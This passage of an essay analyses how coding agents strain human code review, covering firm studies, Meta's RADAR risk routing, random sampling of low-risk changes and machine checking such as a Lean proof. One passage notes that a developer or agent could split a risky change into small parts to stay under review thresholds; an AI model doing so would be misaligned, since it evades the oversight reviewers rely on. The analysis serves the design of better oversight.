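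Counting how often agents ask for help doesn't measure review capacity well either. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. More questions can then mean less delay overall. But the other agents have to wait while the person answers, so the best time to ask depends on what all the agents need. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so, like fan-out, it accounts for the amount of attention but not its quality.

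### Throughput at an audited detection rate

A team can report speed and quality together by stating how much it reviews per hour and what share of planted faults it catches. The team of five would report that it reviews three changes per reviewer-hour and catches 70% of planted faults, with a margin of error of 16 percentage points.

Approval counts and time to merge can't replace this. Suppose the same team doubles its speed, either because better tools let reviewers understand a change in half the time or because reviewers have started to skim. As before, 5% of changes are faulty, and reviewers send back only faulty ones.

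| | Before | Better tools | Skimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed per day | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Minutes per change | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Changes approved per day | 29 | 58 | 59 |
| Planted faults caught | 21 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Faulty changes let through per day | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Combined record | 3 per hour at 70% | 6 per hour at 70% | 6 per hour at 40% |

Time to merge depends on how fast reviewers finish, so it would be about the same with better tools as with skimming. It might even be slightly shorter with skimming, because reviewers who find fewer faults send back fewer changes for rework. Skimming also produces one more approval a day. The two differ more clearly on planted faults, where reviewers with better tools caught 21 of 30 and those who skimmed caught 12. That difference is 30 percentage points, give or take 24, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

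The full record needs only a few more entries:

- hours of review, and the changes and lines reviewed in them
- the share of changes that a person reviewed, with and without the developer who asked for the change
- planted faults caught, and sound changes sent back
- faults found in the audit of approved changes
- the backlog and the age of its oldest change

The measures can also be checked against each other. If the estimated share of faults that get through is 30% based on planted faults but 60% based on the audit, the planted faults are probably too easy to catch. If the detection rate stays steady while the backlog grows, reviewers are still careful but there are too few of them.

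Teams should also keep separate figures for specialised work, such as changes to the payment system, but small samples make this difficult. If a team spreads 30 planted faults evenly over five parts of a product, each part gets only six, and catching four of six is consistent with a very wide range of detection rates. A team that can plant only 30 would learn more by putting most of them where a missed fault would do the most damage.

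## What happened to review when coding agents arrived

Review became slower at companies that adopted coding agents, but the available evidence doesn't suggest that it became shallower on average. In open-source projects, a large share of agent-written changes merge with no human review, though this is almost as common for code that people write. The largest studies don't measure what share of faults reviewers catch, so the evidence on how thorough reviews are comes from indirect signs such as delays, comments, requests for changes and bug reports.

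### A study of companies, in two versions

The most detailed evidence comes from Jellyfish, a company whose software firms use to analyse their engineering teams' activity. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses Jellyfish's records of coding on GitHub, tasks tracked in Jira, calendars, staffing and the use of AI tools. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms.

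Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in December. By autumn, monthly pull requests per developer have risen from 10 to 14 at the first firm and from 10 to 11 at the second, which does not have agents yet. Chen and Stratton would treat the second firm's increase of one as the general trend and attribute the other three at the first firm to agents.

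This works only if the two firms would otherwise have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take longer at some firms than at others for reasons unrelated to growth. The comparison would still be misleading if firms tended to change something else, such as their rules for approving code, when they adopted agents.

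In the August version, agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits (saved sets of changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by resolved Jira issues and completed projects, didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. To check whether firms were resolving harder issues rather than more of them, the authors trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

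The abstract reports longer reviews, more comments and a larger share of changes needing revision. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, average review time rose 49%, comments per pull request rose 35%, and the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%.

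Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that a version of the study dated 14 November has newer data and larger effects. Software Architektur im Stream's podcast episode about the study, *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives the same sample of 655 firms and 720,542 developers.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Period | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
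| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The main change is in finished work, where the November estimate is a 13.7% rise, just above the largest rise consistent with the August estimates. The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that agents increased only the amount of code. Finished work still grew less than a third as fast as lines of code. Agents may have improved during the five extra months, or firms may have learned to use them. The sample also changed, so some of the difference may be unrelated to agents.

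### Where the extra time went

If arrivals rise 35.7% and the time to approval rises 56.1%, as in the November figures, then by Little's law the backlog of changes awaiting approval grows by a factor of 1.357 × 1.561, or about 2.1. This treats the averages as if they came from one typical firm.

Woodruff reports that changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start and that active review then took 58.5% longer. The longer wait doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code. The longer active stage may partly reflect more careful reading, but it probably also includes time when nobody was reading, such as a night between a comment and the reply.

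The study's estimates suggest that review labour per pull request rose far less than the calendar time each review took. Calendar time per pull request rose 58.5%, and the number of pull requests rose 35.7%. If working time per pull request had risen as much as calendar time, total review labour would have more than doubled, but it rose an estimated 43.4%. That is about 6% more labour per pull request, and almost exactly the same amount per line of code as before. These comparisons combine separate estimates, each with its own margin of error.

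Firms found this labour mostly by moving people's time from writing code to checking it. Coding labour fell 22.7%, according to the November estimates. A developer who had spent 25 hours a week coding and five reviewing would now spend about 19 coding and seven reviewing. The August version found no significant effect on employment, so firms don't seem to have hired many extra reviewers.

This counts against the premise that organisations let work through when output outgrows attention. At these firms, some of the extra work waited for review, and people spent more time reviewing. Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp code when there is a surge of it, but withdrew the claim after reading the study.

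Teams couldn't always move reviewers to where they were needed. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Pipeline Mag describes a junior engineer, interviewed for the study, whose project had only one person allowed to approve changes, a senior engineer who could look at the junior's work about once a week. If changes are finished at random times during the week, they wait half a week on average before anyone opens them, even if each review takes only ten minutes. Using an agent that writes the code in five minutes instead of five hours hardly affects that delay.

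### Evidence on whether review became shallower

At these firms, the share of pull requests with changes requested nearly doubled. This is the strongest sign that people were still reading, because reviewers who skim usually request fewer changes.

The rise in comments is weaker evidence because AI tools also write comments. Pipeline Mag reports that they wrote 23.3% of review comments, though they appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. If the comment count includes theirs and the same share applies at firms with agents, then for every 100 comments before agents arrived, there would be 135 afterwards, about 31 from AI tools and 104 from people. People would then have been commenting on each pull request only slightly more than before.

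Woodruff also reports that bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents, though the estimate was a slight decrease. If reviewers had largely stopped checking code while the number of pull requests rose 36%, more bugs would probably have reached users, unless the agents wrote much better code than people had.

Bug reports are a rough measure of what reviewers miss, however, because some faults, such as duplicated code, may cause no trouble for months. Woodruff points out that the study has no data on outages, and that firms paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most. A statistically insignificant estimate can also be compatible with a moderate rise.

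To see what the figures might mean for effective autonomy, suppose that about 15% of pull requests were originally faulty, and that reviewers caught 70% of those and sent back 3% of the sound ones. They would have requested changes on 13% of pull requests and let through four or five faulty ones in every 100.

Now pull requests rise 23% and reviewers request changes on 25% of them, as in the August figures. If reviewers still caught only 70% of faulty changes, about a third of all pull requests would have to be faulty, and 12 faulty ones would get through for every four or five that did before. Bug reports should then have risen noticeably. Reviewers would have to catch about 86% of faulty changes to keep the number that get through the same. In that case, effective autonomy would have fallen from 30% to 14%, even though the firms had given agents more to do.

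The 70% and 3% are invented, and the calculation combines the August figures on review with the November finding on bugs. It also assumes that reviewers kept the same standards for sound code, which is one of the main points in dispute.

### More code, worse drafts or stricter rules

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI can change both how much code people produce and how good the drafts are. Greater productivity sends more drafts to reviewers. If the drafts are also worse, each needs more checking and repair, so review can become a bottleneck even without a large rise in volume. Extra reviewers can deal with more drafts, but if the drafts have got worse, a firm may gain more from better agents or from developers who check the agent's work before submitting it.

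Pipeline Mag argues that draft quality is the main problem, because the average pull request didn't get bigger but reviewers requested changes much more often. But the number of pull requests did rise, and the figures allow a rough comparison of the two causes. If every review has the same chance, *r*, of sending a change back, then

mean number of reviews per change = 1/(1 − *r*).

A rise in *r* from 13% to 25% increases the average number of reviews per change from 1.15 to 1.33, or by 16%. The number of pull requests rose 23%. Together, these increases produce about 43% more reviews, with volume contributing somewhat more than rework. If worse drafts also make each review longer, quality has a larger effect than calculated here.

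If firms had not put more time into review, the queue could have grown without limit. If their reviewers had been busy 80% of the time before agents arrived, 43% more reviews of the same length would have required 114% of their available time.

Reviewers may also have become stricter. In the earlier example, 15% of pull requests were faulty, and reviewers caught 70% of those and sent back 3% of the rest. If the faulty share hadn't changed, they could still have sent back 25% of all pull requests by returning 17% of the sound ones. The junior engineer said the company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Senior engineers may ask for improvements that a colleague would have let pass, and sending them all AI-generated code would also lengthen the queue.

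The company in that example seems to have tightened review because some faults had got through. A firm may check too little until an outage costs it money, then check more. If so, its response depends on noticing the damage and bearing the cost. The example fits neither the idea that review fails as volume grows nor the idea that firms always keep it intact.

When Jellyfish announced a preliminary version, which covered 500 companies, it said that code quality was apparently not suffering. The drafts may still have got worse, since good review can keep the quality of merged code steady while the quality of submissions falls. To check, researchers could give reviewers a mixture of old and new pull requests without saying which were which, and compare how often they requested changes. If reviewers applied the same standards to both and sent back the new ones more often, the drafts had got worse.

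### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed individual developers instead of firms. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier.

The year's gap avoids comparing people in the same week, when many apparent non-users may be using AI privately. But anything else that changed on GitHub during that year could look like an effect of AI. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI. They also confirmed that adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption.

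Researchers estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

| What they counted | Level after adopting all three, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
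| Releases | 1.3 times |

These effects are much larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because Chen and Stratton measure the effect of a firm adopting agents, so their average includes employees who rarely use them. Demirer and colleagues measure people who have started using the tools themselves.

Lines of code and pull requests grew at fairly similar rates at the firms, but among the GitHub developers the ratio of lines to pull requests rose about sevenfold. Some of that code may never have gone through a pull request, since people working on their own projects can often save changes directly to the main version. Where it did, reviewers faced much larger changes, so counting pull requests understates their workload.

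Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, so if AI output becomes 1% cheaper relative to human effort, producers use only 0.25% more of it relative to human effort.

The usual formula for such a stage, with equal weight on both inputs, is

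output = (½*X*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½*H*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)),

where *X* is the output of the previous stage, *H* is human effort and σ is the elasticity. With σ = 0.25 and human effort fixed at 1, this becomes (½*X*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3). The equal weights are an assumption for this illustration, which gives:

| Output of the previous stage | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 1 | Gain if the inputs are perfect substitutes |
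|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 21% | 41% | 50% |
| Grows tenfold | 26% | 216% | 450% |
| Grows without limit | 26% | No limit | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the amount of code raises the number of pull requests by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because people become the constraint. The gain shrinks further at each later stage. If pull requests feed a second stage of the same kind, a 21% increase in pull requests raises that stage's output by only 9%.

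The estimate supports the idea that human work limits what agents can deliver, but it doesn't show how much of that work is review. Between a pull request and a release, people also decide which features belong together, test them, write instructions and choose a date. They may decide that the software isn't worth releasing.

Demand could be another limit, since faster review would do little for software that nobody wants. The researchers counted new applications on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, says that when engineering time was expensive,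 product managers chose what was worth building before anyone wrote it. He says this no longer happens, so the filtering is left to review.

The size of the bottleneck may change quickly. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect AI to address these bottlenecks as it improves. It could write code that needs less review, or it could take over later stages. Of the two, only writing better code would leave the amount of human checking unchanged.

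### Open projects

Public GitHub projects range from software that millions of people depend on to students' weekend experiments, and many have only one active developer. A volunteer project can't assign developers to review instead of coding, as an employer can.

Agarwal and colleagues reportedly found that 34.5% of agents' pull requests merged without human review, compared with 30.5% of people's. The difference of four percentage points is small relative to the rate for people, so much of the missing review comes from how the projects studied work and would exist without agents.

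The two figures are about different risks. A developer who reads the agent's code may well notice a crash or a missing test. But if the agent's instructions misstated the tax rule, the same developer will probably approve code that follows them. An independent reviewer is more likely to notice the mistake.

Even if many open projects merge agents' work unread, that wouldn't contradict the results from companies. Chen and Stratton measure how review changed at firms that mostly had a review process already, and some open projects may never have had one. An agent with the same permissions could have an effective autonomy of 30% at a company and 100% in a personal project where nobody reads the code.

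### What an average can hide

Even within companies, average review times can rise while some changes get no real review. Suppose 100 pull requests used to take 20 hours each to approve. Now developers approve 30 of them within seconds, without anyone reading them, and the other 70 take about 45 hours each. The average has risen by 56%, to just over 31 hours, so a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that review had become slower.

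The rise in requested changes makes this less likely to be true of the typical firm, but doesn't rule it out. Reviewers could request changes on many of the 70 and still approve the 30 unread. That might be a sensible choice if the 30 were spelling corrections. The danger is greatest if the unread changes are long, urgent or in a part of the code that only one busy person understands.

Averages across firms have the same weakness. If nine firms tighten review and one abandons it, the average firm looks more careful even though the tenth firm's customers get unreviewed software. StrongDM's rule that nobody reads the code shows that such firms exist, but not how common they are. Counting very fast approvals of large changes would be more informative than another average, especially if researchers reported the counts for each firm.

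Review may also have become lighter before the pull request stage. Claude Code users increasingly let the agent run commands without asking, while the firms in Chen and Stratton's data put more work into checking pull requests. The same developer could do both, ignoring the agent's intermediate steps but reading the finished code.

### Surveys and vendors' figures

Kerner reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, that was sponsored by CodeRabbit. It covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of respondents said pull requests per developer had risen at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and only 14% said their organisation had clear,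 consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated changes.

The survey's sponsor sells a remedy for the problem that the survey describes, and people struggling with review may be more likely to respond. The 45% figure also measures opinion. Engineers may well know where their work gets stuck, but those waiting for approval notice review more readily than a lack of customer demand. The survey is more useful as a sign that engineers recognise the problem than as an estimate of its size.

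Surveys can also exaggerate how far a practice has spread, because a company can truthfully say it uses AI reviewers even if people still do most of the reviewing. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the agents' own code. In Chen and Stratton's August data, according to Pipeline Mag, nearly 80% of firms had used AI review tools, but the tools appeared on only about one pull request in nine.

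Analytics vendors such as Faros and LinearB use activity records, so their figures avoid the problems of memory and opinion. The figures are still weaker evidence if they only compare teams that use AI heavily with teams that don't, or the same teams before and after adopting AI. Heavy users may have had more work anyway, and delays may have been growing everywhere. Vendors also have products to sell and choose which results to publish.

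Chen and Stratton's data also come from a vendor, Jellyfish, whose customers aren't typical of all software firms. But they explain their method, report results that don't make AI tools look good, and estimate the general trend from firms that haven't yet adopted agents. Jellyfish reviewed the manuscript only to make sure it disclosed no proprietary information.

### The price of slow review

The November version uses the model to project software output over the next five years. Woodruff reports that output would rise 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continued at its current pace. If review sped up as fast as coding, output would rise 341.4%, to 2.8 times the level in the slower scenario.

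The projections assume that the model will keep describing firms well for five years, but in that time agents may write better drafts, and customers may not want so much more software. The projections are a better guide to incentives than to output in 2031. At present, a firm that insists on careful review gives up perhaps a few extra features. If coding keeps getting faster and review doesn't, it will give up more each year.

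Woodruff expects this to pressure firms to make review look faster, for instance by setting targets for time to merge or approving more changes automatically. The firms in the study had so far mostly absorbed the extra load through longer waits and more developer time. They can keep moving time from coding to review only while developers have coding hours left, and the people who know a particular piece of code may run out long before that.

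## Directing review to the output that needs it

A team that doesn't have enough reviewer-hours to check everything can still choose what to review. The team that could read only 30 of its 60 daily changes picked them at random, and 65% of faults got through. If it could pick the 30 most likely to be faulty, it would catch more faults in the same ten hours. Risk routing applies this idea by sending output to human review, machine review or no review according to its estimated risk.

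### Covering faults instead of changes

Meta gives each code change a Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident (a fault that disrupts a live service). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes, which include 60% of the harmful ones. If reviewers read only the flagged changes and detect 70% of the harmful ones among them, then 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% of all harmful changes pass. A team that picked changes at random would have to read 60% of them, six times as many, to do as well.

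That example is more optimistic than the results Meta published two years earlier. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained several models on past changes and tested them on about 181,000 later ones, of which 305 had caused severe incidents. The table uses their best model and again assumes that reviewers detect 70% of the harmful changes they read.

| Share of changes reviewed | Share of harmful changes this includes | Harmful changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass if the team picks at random |
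|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 26.2% | 82% | 96.5% |
| Riskiest 10% | 42.3% | 70% | 93% |
| Riskiest 50% | 88.5% | 38% | 65% |

With a score this good, the team facing 60 changes a day would let through 38% of harmful changes instead of 65%. The score predicts severe incidents, though, so it may do little to find duplicated code or other slow-acting faults.

Routing can even be better than reading everything. Suppose only 30 changes arrive a day, so the team can spend 20 minutes on each, and 30% of the harmful ones pass. If it reads only the riskier 15, for 40 minutes each, and catches 85% as assumed earlier, about 25% pass. But this beats reading everything only if the riskier half contains more than 82% of the harmful changes. With the model that Meta was using in production at the time, that share was 84.6%, so the advantage would have been tiny.

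### How RADAR decides what people review

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because its reviewers were falling behind. Over a year, the average change merged by a person grew 105.9% in lines of code and the number of changes per developer rose 51%, which together imply roughly three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the rise in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

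A change goes through these steps, and if it fails one, it goes to a person:

1. **Author and source.** RADAR separates changes written by people from changes written by automated tools. Some tools apply a fixed rule, such as replacing an outdated function call everywhere. Once people have approved the rule, its changes can merge without individual review. Changes that a language model writes must each pass the remaining steps.
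2. **Eligibility.** Open-source code, code subject to US financial-reporting rules and code that already needs extra reviews are all excluded. Human authors need a suitable role and an on-call rotation, so that somebody is responsible if the change fails.
3. **Risk score.** By default, a person's change must be among the safest 5%. The usual limit for AI tools is the safest 20%, or 50% for those with a strong record. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits, and one effectively ignores the score for automated changes.
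4. **Language-model review.** A model reads the code and looks for safe signals, such as the removal of unused code, and risky ones, such as a logic error. It accepts the change only if every part falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. **Final checks.** The change must pass fixed automated checks. A tool's change then merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge immediately and have a colleague review the change afterwards, and RADAR waives that later review if the change meets stricter criteria.

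RADAR also sets conditions for Meta's own coding agent, RACER, which works from "runbooks", or prepared prompts for particular jobs such as removing dead code. A runbook qualifies only if, over the past 60 days, it has caused no incidents, had few changes rejected by humans or reverted (undone after merging), and merged enough changes to judge it by. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes. RADAR would block a runbook with a history of reverts even if its code were identical to that of a runbook that qualified.

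RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time the paper came out. This supports the premise that organisations let work through without human review when there is more of it than people can review, although Meta did so openly and chose which work could skip review. It also shows that permissions can depend on review capacity, since Meta allowed some of its tools to merge changes without human reviewers because it was short of them.

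### Why a low incident rate proves little

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR's changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. RADAR accepted only changes that already looked safe, so these rates do not establish that automated review is safer than human review.

The 2024 test gives some idea of how much selection alone can lower the incident rate. The safest half of changes contained 11.5% of the incidents, so its incident rate was about an eighth of the other half's. RADAR also selects by source, content and track record, which could plausibly account for the rest of the difference.

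The rates also seem to be shares of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. If all the reverts and incidents came from the changes it merged, the revert rate for those would be just over half that of other changes, and the incident rate about a thirtieth. The paper acknowledges that Meta didn't assign changes at random, and that it can be hard to tell which change caused an incident when several merge close together.

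A fairer test would be to send a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers and compare the results with the other half. I expect few incidents in either half, so the test would have to be large, but Meta has enough changes to run it.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, a randomised trial of breast screening, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, among 105,915 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and reduced reading work by 44.2%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which radiologists may have missed, were 12% less common with AI support, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that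 this difference wasn't statistically significant.

This is much stronger evidence than Meta's, but the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so routing may explain only part of the result. Even the lowest-risk mammograms had a human reader, unlike many of RADAR's changes.

### Sampling the remainder

A team that reviews only the changes with high risk scores can't tell how many faults are in the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and 30 of those are among the 100 with the highest scores. Reviewers who read only those 100 may never learn of the other 20 faults. If the team then retrains the scoring model on what its reviewers found, the model gets better at flagging familiar faults but no better at flagging the kinds it misses.

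The remedy is to review some of the low-risk changes too, chosen at random. If the team reads 5% of the other 900 changes, or 45, it will find about one faulty change on average. Since each of these had a one-in-20 chance of selection, that one stands for 20. In general, if reviewers miss nothing in what they read,

estimated number of faulty changes = sum of 1 ÷ (chance of selection), over the faulty changes found.

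Here that gives 30 × 1 + 1 × 20 = 50, which is correct. If the team forgot the weights, it would calculate that 31 of 145 changes were faulty, or 21%, when the true rate is 5%. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives a formal example of the same mistake. If people check every item that scores above the midpoint and almost none below it, the simple average of the checked items can be wrong by a quarter of the scale. A single fault in a sample of 45 gives a very rough estimate, so the team would have to combine several months of samples.

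The US Internal Revenue Service audits some tax returns because they look suspicious and about 15,000 a year at random. It trains its risk model only on the random audits. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year to audit.

| How the simulation chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimating underpayment across all returns |
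|---|---|---|
| By risk only | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| By risk, with a 10% random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| At random, with better odds for risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% |
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Giving up about 5% of the tax found made the estimates much less biased. But the method with the 0.4% error was accurate only on average, and its individual estimates had a standard deviation of 31%. An agency that needed a reliable figure every year would therefore have to accept finding a little less tax.

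### Whether anyone can undo it

The cost of a fault matters as well as its likelihood. Suppose a new button has a 10% chance of looking wrong and would cost $50 to fix, while a script that deletes old customer records has a 1% chance of deleting the wrong ones, at a cost of $100,000. The expected loss is $5 for the button and $1,000 for the script, but ranking them only by the chance of a fault would put the button first in line for review.

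In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) recommends matching the amount of review to how much harm a mistake could do. A configuration change might need only an automated check and a glance, while a change to payments would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person responsible for that system.

How easily people can undo a change also depends on when it merges. During weekend freezes, Meta held back the riskiest 5% of changes because fewer engineers were available to fix problems. In periods of very heavy use, such as around Black Friday, it held back the riskiest 50%.

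RADAR's reviews after merging rely on being able to undo mistakes. That seems reasonable for most code, but reverting code doesn't always reverse its effects. If an agent's invoice fix gets the tax wrong, a developer can restore the old code in minutes, but customers will still have the wrong invoices. A routing rule should therefore depend on what the code will have done by the time somebody notices a fault.

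### Moving work upstream

A team can also reduce reviewers' work by catching problems before a change reaches them. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. About 640 survey respondents reported which strategies they had used or seen used, and which two had helped most. The table shows six of the 14 strategies.

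| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what a change is for and why they made it that way | 36% | 26% |
| Teams document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Changes must be ready to merge before anyone reviews them | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
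| Tools or processes help decide what to review first | 17% | 8% |

The ranking partly reflects how common each strategy is. Dividing the second figure by the first puts explanations of intent at the top of these six (72%), followed by self-review (66%) and blocking large changes (61%). Tools for deciding what to review first, the closest to risk routing, get 47%, which is respectable for something few developers have seen. But these are opinions, and as the paper points out, a strategy people find helpful may not improve the results of review.

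Self-review could make a large difference to a busy queue. In the earlier example of rework, returned changes raised the load to 32 reviews a day, two more than the team could do. If authors' own checks cut the share sent back from a quarter to 15%, the load would fall to about 28 and the queue would be stable again.

Letting self-review replace a colleague's review is riskier. Meta has tried this with a system called ARCTIC. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) explains that ARCTIC uses the developer's conversation with the agent to infer what the developer wanted, describes what the code does, and scores the difference. If the two match and ARCTIC finds nothing that needs attention, the developer can confirm that the change is correct and merge it.

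Meta attributed no defects to these self-reviewed changes, but people reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. Authors opted in and only 78 a week were completing the process, so a few reverts could explain the gap. Still, changes picked for looking safe should do better than average, as RADAR's did.

Explaining intent matters more when an agent wrote the code, because the reviewer can't assume anyone thought the change through. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about changes that had passed their automated tests. For low-risk cleanup, 86.2% would accept a person's change without further explanation, but only 73.6% would accept an AI's. Osmani suggests refusing to review a change until it comes with a statement of its purpose, test results and proof that somebody ran it.

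Reviewing the plan moves human review even earlier, before the agent writes any code. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who merges around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans, runs 20 to 30 agents on them for hours, and relies on an automated check before merging. Correcting a mistake in a plan takes a minute, but correcting it in finished code may mean starting again. Chen works alone and without a large old codebase, however, and Osmani warns that a team with many users would get worse results from copying his approach.

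### Where routing fails

In Meta's 2024 test, only 0.17% of changes caused severe incidents. Even among the riskiest 10% of changes, only about 0.7% did. People are bad at spotting rare problems, so the 70% detection rate assumed above may be too high even for reviewers who see only flagged changes. Rare harms also leave few examples to train on. For example, a company that has never leaked its customer database has no record of a change that caused such a leak.

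**Misjudged risk.** In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) describe a risk model they built for Amazon's Prime Video. It found 79% of the commits that had caused incidents while flagging only about 4% of all commits, but it would have let the other fifth of the harmful commits through as safe. The result may overstate the model's accuracy, because the training and test commits came from the same period, whereas Meta tested its models on changes made after those it trained them on.

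Simple rules can be much worse at identifying which changes need review. When the Prime Video model used only measures of size, such as lines added and files changed, it found 61% of the harmful commits, and nearly half of its warnings were false alarms. Code complexity was a better predictor, so a rule like "review anything over 500 lines" would miss many harmful commits.

Agents also weaken some of the usual clues about which code needs close review. Reviewers have long read a trusted colleague's code less closely, and Meta's 2024 production model included the number of changes the author had previously merged. If an agent wrote the code, the experience of the developer who submitted it is a less useful guide. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues now reviews every pull request as closely as they once reviewed only an intern's.

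**Changes that seem harmless alone can cause harm together.** Suppose one change writes customers' phone numbers to a log and another lets contractors read that log. Each could pass as low-risk, but together they expose private data. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) lists "subtle interactions" among the causes of severe incidents at a company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Newman and colleagues' interviewees describe "little regressions" accumulating, and one team had so many interdependent changes open at once that nobody could tell what merging one would do.

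This complicates the advice to keep changes small. Small changes are easier to review, but a developer or agent that splits a risky change into ten parts may get all ten under the threshold, so nobody reviews them. A reviewer could catch this by regularly reading everything one agent has changed in a part of the product over the past week as if it were a single change. RADAR's 60-day record adds up the incidents and reverts from each runbook, but forty changes that each make a page slightly slower might cause neither.

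## When machines do the checking

Risk routing reduces how much people have to read. A machine that could reliably tell good work from bad would go further. Agents could then produce far more work than people can read, without more faults getting through, and human review capacity would no longer determine how autonomous the agents are in practice. How close machines come to this depends on what people still have to examine after a machine has finished checking.

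| Machine check | What it decides | What people still have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether each step of a proof follows from the rules | The statement, its definitions and the checker itself |
| Action classifier | Whether an action looks safe and authorised | The actions it hands back, and how often it is wrong |
| Language-model reviewer | Whether a change looks correct | The purpose of the change, the reviewer's comments and a sample of what it passed |

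### Seventeen million lines of proof

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He produced it with Claude in Lean, a language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step of a proof. The proof has 17 million lines. At 200 lines an hour, the fastest pace that the Personal Software Process recommends for reviewing code, one person would need 85,000 hours, or over 40 working years, to read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a kernel called nanoda checked it in 28 minutes.

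The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, on four grounds:

1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's statement.
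4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

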